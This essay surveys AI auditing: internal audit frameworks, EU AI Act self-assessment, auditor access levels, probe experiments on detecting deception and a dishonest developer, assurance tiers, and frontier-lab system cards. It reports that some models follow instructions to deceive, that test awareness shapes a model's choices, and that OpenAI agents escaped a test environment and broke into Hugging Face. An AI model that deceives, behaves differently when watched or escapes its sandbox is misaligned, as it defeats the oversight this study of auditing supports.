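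In the reflection stage, the company decides how to respond to what the audit found. The auditors and engineers write a plan together, which might include retraining the model or removing an input. They can also advise against launching the product, which Raji and her co-authors think might happen with their other hypothetical product, a tool that predicts child abuse. The company keeps the records in a design history file, an idea from medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions, and condenses the file into a summary report.

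The framework does not specify how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Its creators point out that safety engineers usually define a threshold for acceptable risk, and suggest that something similar could develop for ethics. Until a company sets a threshold, its management can accept the ten-point gap and still say truthfully that it completed the audit. The company's principles may be too vague to determine whether the gap is acceptable. The framework also does not specify which systems a company should audit.

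### Practice since 2020

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, still count the 2020 framework among the few that cover a system from start to finish. They say most tools for evaluating AI come with no evidence that they work. Their own process adds interview questions for everyone involved, a chart of who is responsible at each stage, a rubric of good practice and a template for the report. Unlike Raji and her co-authors, they tried their process on real systems, a document-tagging tool at a large company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The early results were encouraging, but they say larger and longer studies are needed to establish its long-term value. They designed the process for outsiders to avoid conflicts of interest, but a company's own staff can also use it.

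Audit departments have been slower to appear at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In the 2024 revision of his paper, Schuett concluded from public information that none of them seemed to have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that these companies hire outsiders to test particular capabilities and obtain security certificates, but they find little evidence that anyone checks the companies' governance as a whole. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models may change this. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well the company manages systemic risk, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require an audit department to do this.

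### Builders, risk managers and auditors

Companies with an internal audit team often follow the Three Lines Model, which is especially popular in finance. At the loan model's provider, the engineers and sales staff would be responsible for the risks their product creates. A risk or compliance team would advise them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The auditors would take no part in either job and would check whether both groups do theirs properly.

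The auditors report to the board because its outside members work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett says the board should get a report from the head of risk on how large the risks are, and one from the head of audit on how far to trust it. For example, if the head of risk reports that the loan model passed its bias tests, the head of audit might add that the tests left out everyone with less than two years in their job. The board can then question the executives and, if necessary, replace them. This makes the board a forum in Bovens's terms, but it is inside the company, and its members may be as keen as the executives for the product to sell.

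The five-stage audit does not fully maintain this separation. Auditors who write missing documents or help draft the remediation plan are doing some of the builders' work, and if they return a year later to see whether the plan succeeded, they will be checking their own work. Small companies have a similar problem when only the auditor is available to challenge the engineers. One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which staff may not audit anything they recently helped design. Another is to use outside auditors. According to Gomez and colleagues, the British bank Monzo outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

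Gomez and her co-authors also distinguish between audits of the model, the technical systems around it and the company's governance. Governance audits are the cheapest, since they mostly involve interviewing people and reading documents, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had not fixed a vulnerability it knew about.

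### Self-checking under the AI Act

The AI Act relies heavily on providers checking themselves. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, but not an audit department. The quality management system consists of written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, these must cover design, data management, risk management, record-keeping and incident reporting. They must also specify which tests the provider runs before, during and after development, how often it runs them, and what managers and other staff are responsible for.

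That last item could support separating builders from checkers, but the article does not require it. How the provider implements the system depends on its size, and the Omnibus extended a simplified version, previously limited to the smallest companies, to all small and medium-sized ones. If the bank had built the loan model itself, it could meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting would still fall under the AI Act.

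Before selling an AI system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the Act prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body (Springlex, 2024). Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Then it verifies that how it designed the AI system and how it will monitor it match the documentation. If all three checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system.

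The provider of the loan model would therefore compare its own system with a file it wrote, under procedures it also wrote. The annex does not require the people who do this to be different from those who built the model. The assessment adds no independent evidence, but it still has some value because the provider must sign a declaration that an authority can later compare with the data and the test reports, and signing a false one is a risk for the provider.

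Standards could make self-audits more demanding. A draft European standard published in October 2025, prEN 18286, turns Article 17 into specific controls that a company can implement and audit. The law firm CMS explains that once the EU adopts the standard and cites it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that providers that follow it comply with the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a provider that interprets the law without a standard bears the risk of misreading it. They also doubt that standards bodies have the expertise to judge effects on human rights, and expect industry's influence on those bodies to favour paperwork for authorities over information for users.

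### Systems that need an outside body

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main listed use for which a provider may need a notified body. The provider must use one if there are no official standards or substitute specifications from the Commission, if it has not fully applied the standards, or if the relevant standard carries a restriction (activeMind.legal). Otherwise it can choose internal control. If the standards are still missing when the rules start to apply in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body, while providers of credit models will still assess their own. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

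Under the procedure in *Annex VII*, a notified body examines a provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. This lets it see how the provider works over time, which a single inspection before sale would not.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council clarified that a manufacturer does not need an outside body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer may do the assessment itself if product law allows this and it has applied official standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the system. The Commission is to carry out any required outside assessment of a system that the AI Office supervises.

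Gyevnar and his co-authors worry that if replacing an outdated explanation tool counts as a substantial modification, the provider will have to repeat the assessment, and may keep the old tool to avoid doing so. Self-assessment presumably makes this less likely, because the provider can repeat the check internally instead of going back to an outside body.

### Explanation methods as internal tools

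Explanation methods suit internal auditors, as they suit developers, because both can test whatever an explanation suggests. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti show how an internal auditor might use these methods. They trained a random forest on the German Credit data, and it classified 74% of 200 test loans correctly. For one application, the model predicted an 82% probability of a bad loan, and LIME identified a low checking account balance and the applicant's young age as the main reasons.

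An auditor at the provider could ask the engineers why the model uses age, change the age on the application and run it again, or check whether SHAP gives the same result. The engineers would normally want to know too, since a fault is easier to fix before the bank has the model.

The shared goal weakens when the auditor has to decide whether the model complies with the law. An engineer whose launch depends on the result has a reason to present the explanation that looks best, and a clear explanation can make people trust a model more than they should. Damen and colleagues suggest that auditors add an explanation tool of their own, so that the developers no longer choose the method. But programming is not the main skill of most internal auditors, so they would probably need outside help. LIME also involves randomness, so an auditor who repeats the analysis may get a different answer.

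The same test results give the auditor better evidence about compliance. Of the 165 borrowers who were good risks, the model classed 38 (23%) as bad. The auditor could calculate that rate separately for younger and older borrowers, or for women and men, without explaining any decisions. With only 200 loans the groups would be small, but a provider should have more data. If one group fared much worse, an explanation method could help the engineers find the input responsible.

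### Access without independence

Raji and her co-authors see access as the main advantage of internal auditing. Outside auditors can often test only a system's outputs, while employees can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model. Employees can also check whether people follow the rules. Gomez and her co-authors write that in the Boeing 737 MAX case, documented procedures existed, but audits of actual operations found that people systematically failed to follow them. Security is another argument for internal audits of very capable models, because auditors who work inside the company do not have to take sensitive material out of it.

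Timing matters just as much, because an internal auditor who finds the loan model's ten-point gap before launch can prevent the refusals it would cause. An authority that finds the gap after two years can order a correction, but thousands of people may already have been refused loans. Audit findings also go out of date. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, so a provider that retrains its model every three months would spend much of the year selling versions that no auditor had seen. Gomez and her co-authors suggest unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks when something important changes, along with automated checks for systems that produce suitable data. However, more frequent audits take up more of the engineers' time.

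The employer's control over its auditors weakens internal audits. Managers can keep an awkward question out of an audit by deciding what the audit covers. To limit this, professional practice has the head of audit propose a plan based on the company's risks for the board to approve. But according to Schuett, senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. A company in a hurry to launch may also press them to finish early. Another weakness is that few people know both AI and auditing. Raji and her co-authors, who favour internal audits, concede that the auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and that the audits could become reputation management.

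The findings of an internal audit normally stay inside the company, so customers and the public cannot tell a careful audit from a superficial one. They may not even learn that an audit found a problem and the managers decided to accept it.

Schuett reports that studies from other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The link does not prove that the audits caused the improvement, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. In the industries that Raji and her co-authors took as models, regulators also require several checks, of which internal audit is only one. This evidence supports having internal audits but gives little support for relying on them alone.

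### Records that outsiders can use

An internal audit can still help an outsider later, if the company keeps records that someone else can test. The most important step is for the loan model's auditors to write down, before testing, which groups they will compare, which measure they will use and how large a gap they will accept. An authority can then check whether they kept to this plan. If they choose the measure after seeing the results, they can pick one that the model passes, much as a lender can pick a ranking rule after seeing the candidate explanations.

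Dates also matter because they show what the company knew when it launched the system. The test reports in the technical file are dated, but an audit produces many other records, including interview notes, rejected designs and the reasons for accepting a risk. The design history file would preserve these. It would be most convincing if staff added to it as they worked and could not alter earlier entries.

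It is harder to get a provider to keep unfavourable results, because they can be used as evidence against it. The ten-point gap in an old test report could show that the provider knew about the problem and sold the model anyway. But it could also show that the provider found the gap, retrained the model and tested it again, which is a much better defence than a single good result. A numbered list of every planned test would help, because it would make a missing report easy to notice.

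The people who ran the tests may be the only ones who know that a report is missing, and they may stay silent out of loyalty or fear of losing their jobs. Schuett proposes that they go to the audit department, because it is independent of management and can take the matter to the board without making sensitive information public. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and their manager threatens to fire them if they speak up. The proposal works only if the department really is independent. An engineer who suspects that the head of audit answers to the same manager would need someone outside the company to report to.

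## What an outside auditor can establish

An outside auditor has to run cases through a provider's model to check whether the provider's explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can do this no longer needs the explanations, because the auditor can submit applications and measure directly whether the model treats groups differently. The auditor designs this test, so the ambiguity of explanations doesn't affect the result.

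An outside auditor can test the model to find out what it does, such as whether it approves women less often than men with similar finances, or whether the score changes when only the postcode changes. An explanation of one refusal is at best a hint about either. Bordt et al. also recommend testing when the auditor has the source code and training data. Such an auditor could confirm that the provider ran its explanation tool properly, but would learn more from testing the model.

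An auditor cannot find out what people did by testing a model directly. Queries will not show why the engineers added length of employment as an input, whether they had permission to use the training data, or whether they examined it for bias, as Article 10 of the AI Act requires. Two providers could sell identical models, one after careful testing and the other after none, and an auditor would get the same answers from both. Bordt and colleagues do not claim that queries can settle every legally relevant question, and they leave open which ones queries can settle.

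An auditor also has to examine explanations that the law regulates. For example, checking whether a US lender gave its actual reasons for refusing an applicant requires comparing its refusal letters with the model.

### A test of the loan model

Suppose the bank's supervisor asks an auditor whether the loan model approves two groups of applicants at the same rate. The true rates are 60% and 55%, but the auditor can only estimate them from a sample, and in a small sample a five-point difference could easily be luck. The auditor therefore starts by working out how many cases to test. A standard formula is

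n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the risk of reporting a gap when there is none. For a 5% risk, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. This gives

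n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

The auditor needs about 1,530 cases from each group, or 3,060 in all. Smaller gaps require far more cases, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. About 290 women and 290 men would be enough to detect the gap in the earlier example, where the model refused 30% of women and 20% of men. Distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 59% would take about 37,800 cases per group, and a small lender may not have that many applicants.

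If the sample shows 60% and 55%, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 1.5 to 8.5 points. A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a real gap, since with 80% power one audit in five would miss a gap of five points.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number. If the auditor uses applications from the bank's records, the approval rates describe the bank's applicants, whereas invented applications or a public dataset may describe different people. The auditor could also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. This takes few cases and shows whether the model uses sex directly, but it would miss a model that refuses more women because it penalises short employment.

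### What the result leaves open

A five-point gap does not establish unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt, which a lender can normally take into account. The auditor can compare people with similar finances, as New York's regulator did with the Apple Card data, but someone has to decide which characteristics to hold equal. If women have shorter job histories on average and the auditor compares only women and men with equally long histories, the comparison removes the effect the supervisor wanted to measure.

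The bank may also have a lawful justification for a rule that disadvantages one group, for example that the rule predicts repayment. An auditor can measure how well length of employment predicts repayment and test whether a model without it would be much less accurate. An authority or a court has to decide whether that justifies the gap.

The result also depends on the measure of fairness. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. An auditing tool called AVOIR later confirmed both claims.

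Finally, the auditor needs to know that the model under test is the one that scores applicants. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists. The study drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during it. A mismatch can also be innocent, for instance if the provider has updated the model since giving the auditor a copy.

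For the loan model, the auditor could rerun applications that the bank has already scored and compare the results with the scores in the bank's records. If several thousand match exactly, the model the auditor tested is almost certainly the one the bank used, at least for that period. This check relies on the records being genuine, a weakness that cryptographic proof might reduce.

### What each level of access can settle

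Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. At the time, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on queries. The paper distinguishes several levels of access, which the table applies to the loan model.

| Access level | What the auditor can examine | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
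| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Whether approval rates differ; whether changing one input changes the decision | Causes, rare failures, the provider's conduct |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or part of the model's internal activity | How close each refusal was to approval | Most of the model's inner workings |
| White-box | All parameters and internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | Which inputs and internal steps produce a gap | Where the data came from, what the provider knew |
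| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Whether the provider tested for bias and described its data truthfully | Whether the model behaves as the documents say |

Casper and his co-authors give several reasons why queries are not enough. A modern AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures. Queries also don't show which part of a system caused a result. If the bank's software refuses everyone from one town, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the credit model or a separate fraud filter did it. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

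Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system. The auditor can query the system to see how it would behave in practice, including in situations that have not yet occurred. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of opening up the model. Their position is compatible with the view that such access is not sufficient. An auditor can use it to establish fairly well whether approval rates are unequal, which is often where a discrimination inquiry starts.

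Grey-box access can mean seeing the loan model's raw scores. An auditor could use them to check whether applicants from one group cluster just below the threshold. The decisions alone wouldn't show this, because a refusal looks the same whether the applicant missed by one point or by fifty.

With white-box access, auditors can calculate how small changes inside the model affect its output and use the results to find failures, rather than guessing at inputs that might cause them. They can also study whether the model's internal activity carries information about ethnicity, or train the model further to bring out capabilities that ordinary queries do not reveal. These techniques probably matter more for a language model, which accepts almost any text, than for a credit model with twenty inputs. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any analysis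 on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

Only outside-the-box access lets an auditor examine the provider's conduct. Training data can show that young applicants are missing, and internal reports can show that the provider knew. Interviews with staff may reveal why nobody acted. This access can range from a short summary of a model to complete records of its training and testing, which are much more informative. An auditor who has only documents, however complete, cannot query the model and so cannot confirm that the documents are accurate.

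Access also depends on who the auditor is. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, researchers and campaign groups typically have only black-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators may have either grey-box or white-box access. Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether auditors who report no problems searched thoroughly.

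### Trading access for data and computing power

Providers resist deep access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

The researchers simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes. A probe receives the information an auditor would have and learns to produce the answer the auditor wants. Because the researchers already knew the right answers, they could train probes with many combinations of data, computing power and access to the model, and measure how well each did. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. The lowest level of access included only the model's final output. Higher levels added its raw scores or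 word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output.

The researchers then drew lines through combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects "much access, few queries" with "little access, many queries", an auditor can substitute one for the other. If adding access leaves performance unchanged, there is no reason to demand more access for that task.

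They tried this on three tasks. In the table, a score of 0.5 for detecting false answers and lies means guessing, and 1 means perfect detection.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | More computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
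| Detect false answers from the developer | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the score from 0.50 by about 0.19 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies by language models | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

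In the fairness task, an error of 0.05 means misjudging the gap by five percentage points. Probes with 100 queries and plenty of computing power estimated the gap quite accurately from the final predictions alone. Goyal and his co-authors explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs. Data and computing power can therefore largely replace deeper access in this task.

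A hundred queries is far fewer than the 3,060 cases in the loan example. With 50 cases per group, a plain comparison of approval rates would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. The probes had trained on 1,155 similar models whose true gaps the researchers had measured, an advantage a real auditor lacks. The fairness figures also come from plots that show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so a typical run would do worse. A supervisor with a single loan model should still plan for thousands of cases.

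In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. An auditor who doubts that a provider is answering honestly therefore has good reason to insist on access to the model's internals.

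The lie-detection task falls between the two. The researchers used transcripts in which models either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. On average, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, so more data made up for most of the missing access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. A legal rule on access that suits one model may therefore be too weak or too strict for another.

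The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often made the results slightly worse. This is a serious limitation because a real auditor seldom knows in advance what form a deception will take.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, for each purpose. This seems sensible for the loan model. To compare approval rates, the supervisor should ask for application records and a generous query limit before it argues about parameters. The experiments did not cover documents or training data, so they are not evidence that more queries could replace either. Most of the models also had only five inputs.

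### Using answers the auditor already knows

An auditor can make a test more reliable by bringing their own knowledge. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor submits the cases and checks whether the model treats groups equally and whether its answers match the known ones about as often as an honest model's would. If the model treats groups equally but is unusually inaccurate, the auditor has a reason to look further.

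Formally, the auditor treats the answers of a model h as believable if

L(h, D) < τ

where D is the auditor's dataset, L measures how far the answers depart from the known ones, and τ is the largest departure the auditor will accept. No model is perfect, so τ cannot be zero. Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors suggest basing it on the error rate of the best available models for the same task.

The auditor's dataset has to be private, because the second check provably gives no protection if the provider knows what the auditor expects. Auditors who rely on a well-known public dataset are therefore in a weak position, even if the dataset is large and accurate. The check also gives no protection when the known answers show no gap between the groups, and it works best when they show a gap that is large compared with τ.

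The researchers tested the method on US census records, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities, using between 100 and 5,000 cases. When the task was to judge whether a person was smiling, the unfairness that a dishonest provider could hide shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models rarely err and the auditor can set a strict τ. In the other settings they report, some unfairness could stay hidden even with the largest samples.

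Repayment is much harder to predict than a smile, so the loan model would probably resemble the difficult cases. The auditor could use past loans with known outcomes, but these leave out everyone the bank refused. The mathematics also relies on an honest provider always passing the check. In practice, an honest provider with a poor model might fail, so a failure justifies investigation but does not prove deceit.

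### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) propose a scale for how far readers can trust an audit of a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the others. For example, a company may have a well-protected public product and a riskier version that only its staff use.

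| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records, interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
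| 3: high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

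At the first level, the auditors mostly take the company's word for whatever they cannot test. At the second, they repeat some of the company's tests, compare its policies with what staff do, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. This is the lowest level at which an auditor might catch a company that ran twenty tests and filed only the best result. The fourth level is meant to satisfy parties that assume the company will cheat if it can, such as governments checking an international agreement.

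Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level for frontier models generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, but thought that with enough investment the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

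Like Gomez and her co-authors, they want a new review after any significant change. Each audit conclusion would name the model version and settings it covers and would lapse when either changes significantly.

The scale makes a vague word like "audited" more precise, but it is still a proposal. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would benefit if audits became standard. Checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence would be a useful test of the scale, and Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to measure this.

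### Audits and consultancy reviews

A company can hire the same outsiders for an audit or for advice, and may call both an audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit from a test. A test records how a system behaved under particular conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the evidence is enough to support a stated conclusion, and state the scope and limits of that judgement. For example, "The model approved 60% of one group and 55% of the other" is a test result. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a stated criterion and says which applicants, period and model version the conclusion covers.

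In a consultancy review, the client normally chooses the question and decides what to do with the advice. The consultant may recommend a better training set without judging whether the current model complies with the law. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish audits, which mostly check a system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also covers how people build the system and aims to improve it along the way. They prefer assurance, partly because problems are cheaper to fix early. This is a good reason for a provider to seek advice, but a supervisor cannot treat the advice as evidence of compliance.

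An outside firm that both audits and consults for the same company ends up checking its own work, as some internal auditors do. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a strict boundary between the two roles.

### Who appoints, pays and directs the auditor

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by the audit firm BABL AI, describes the roles under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than ordinary financial audits. A regulator, the company under examination or someone else may commission the work. In the loan example, that could be the supervisor, the provider or the bank.

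The company being audited often hires the auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six US technology companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor hired this way may soften a finding to win next year's contract, even if this year's fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

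They propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that other team members disclose any they hold. Cooling-off periods should apply to people who move between a company and its auditor. An audit firm should also not depend heavily on one client. Other industries often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees, but this may be too strict for frontier AI, which has few companies to audit. Experts are also scarce, and many own shares in the companies concerned, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. From the third level of assurance, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

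Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Auditors would then not be paid directly by the company they were auditing, but their money would still come from the industry, so their independence would depend largely on who ran the fund. An authority could also appoint the auditor, as the European Commission can when it evaluates a general-purpose model.

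A company that sets the scope of an external audit can keep awkward questions out of it, as managers can with an internal one. Brundage and colleagues propose that the contract set the initial scope and the auditor choose the methods and measures. The auditor could also widen the inquiry if something unexpected turned up. The report would list everything left out and explain why. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already may.

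The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The company could correct factual errors before publication, but its objections would go on record. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets. This concern can be real, but the public cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration.

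Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation in which OpenAI had much of this control. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

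## What frontier AI companies publish and who checks it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, publish far more about them than a refused applicant learns about the loan model. A release can come with a hundred pages or more of test results. The companies choose most of the tests, run them and write up the results, so these pages are largely provider-chosen explanations. Some also report what outside evaluators found, and a few claims are about things any customer can try.

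### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it will do if a model has them. Google published its first in May 2024 and had revised it twice by September 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework.

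Writing down thresholds before testing has the same advantage as in an internal audit, but a company can still revise them later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a change may improve a vague definition, or it may let a model pass that was about to cross the old threshold. Readers who have both versions of the policy can at least compare them.

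A system card accompanies a model's release and reports how the model did in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on subjects including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), invented facts, alignment and dangerous capabilities. Google's equivalent for its latest model is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A card usually also places the model on the framework's scale. On a scale it wrote itself, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

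A risk report can cover several models, including unreleased ones, and presents an argument about how much danger they pose. Anthropic's August report bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first two are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Engineers call such a structured argument a safety case. The structure lets a critical reader challenge one claim and see which others depend on it. For instance, if models could hide their abilities, tests in which they seemed harmless would be weaker evidence that they are safe. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. This may catch errors, but it isn't an independent check because Anthropic trained Claude.

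### One system card, claim by claim

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. The table sorts some claims from the card and the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), by who could check them.

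| Claim | Who could check it | What they would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor | Any customer | A paid account and a clock |
| The model has not reached Anthropic's second biological threshold | Readers, in part | Anthropic's policy and the published results |
| The model is well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers | An outside evaluator | Early access, plus information from Anthropic |
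| Most participants in a biology trial thought they could not have finished in time without the model | Anthropic | The trial records |
| In 43% of test transcripts, awareness of being tested shaped one of the model's choices | Anthropic | Tools that read the model's internal activity |

Claims about speed and price are the easiest to check, but they have little to do with safety. Customers can also see how Fable responds to dangerous requests, though not what the model would do without its safeguards.

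Readers can do more by comparing the company's judgements with its published evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews these cards at length, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model had not reached the second biological threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it. He also disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached a threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz could challenge the decision using public material only because METR, which had inside access, had published its estimate.

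METR also examined the model before release, using access to it and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though METR was not certain. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", so readers have to assume that the released version behaves similarly.

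An outside evaluation can also add less than a system card implies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version states in its summary that METR's external testing was consistent with the company's own assessment that the risk from automated AI research was low. The two organisations agreed partly because they were looking at the same data. METR (2026) states at the start of its summary that it based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR supplemented this information with its own tests over ten business days.

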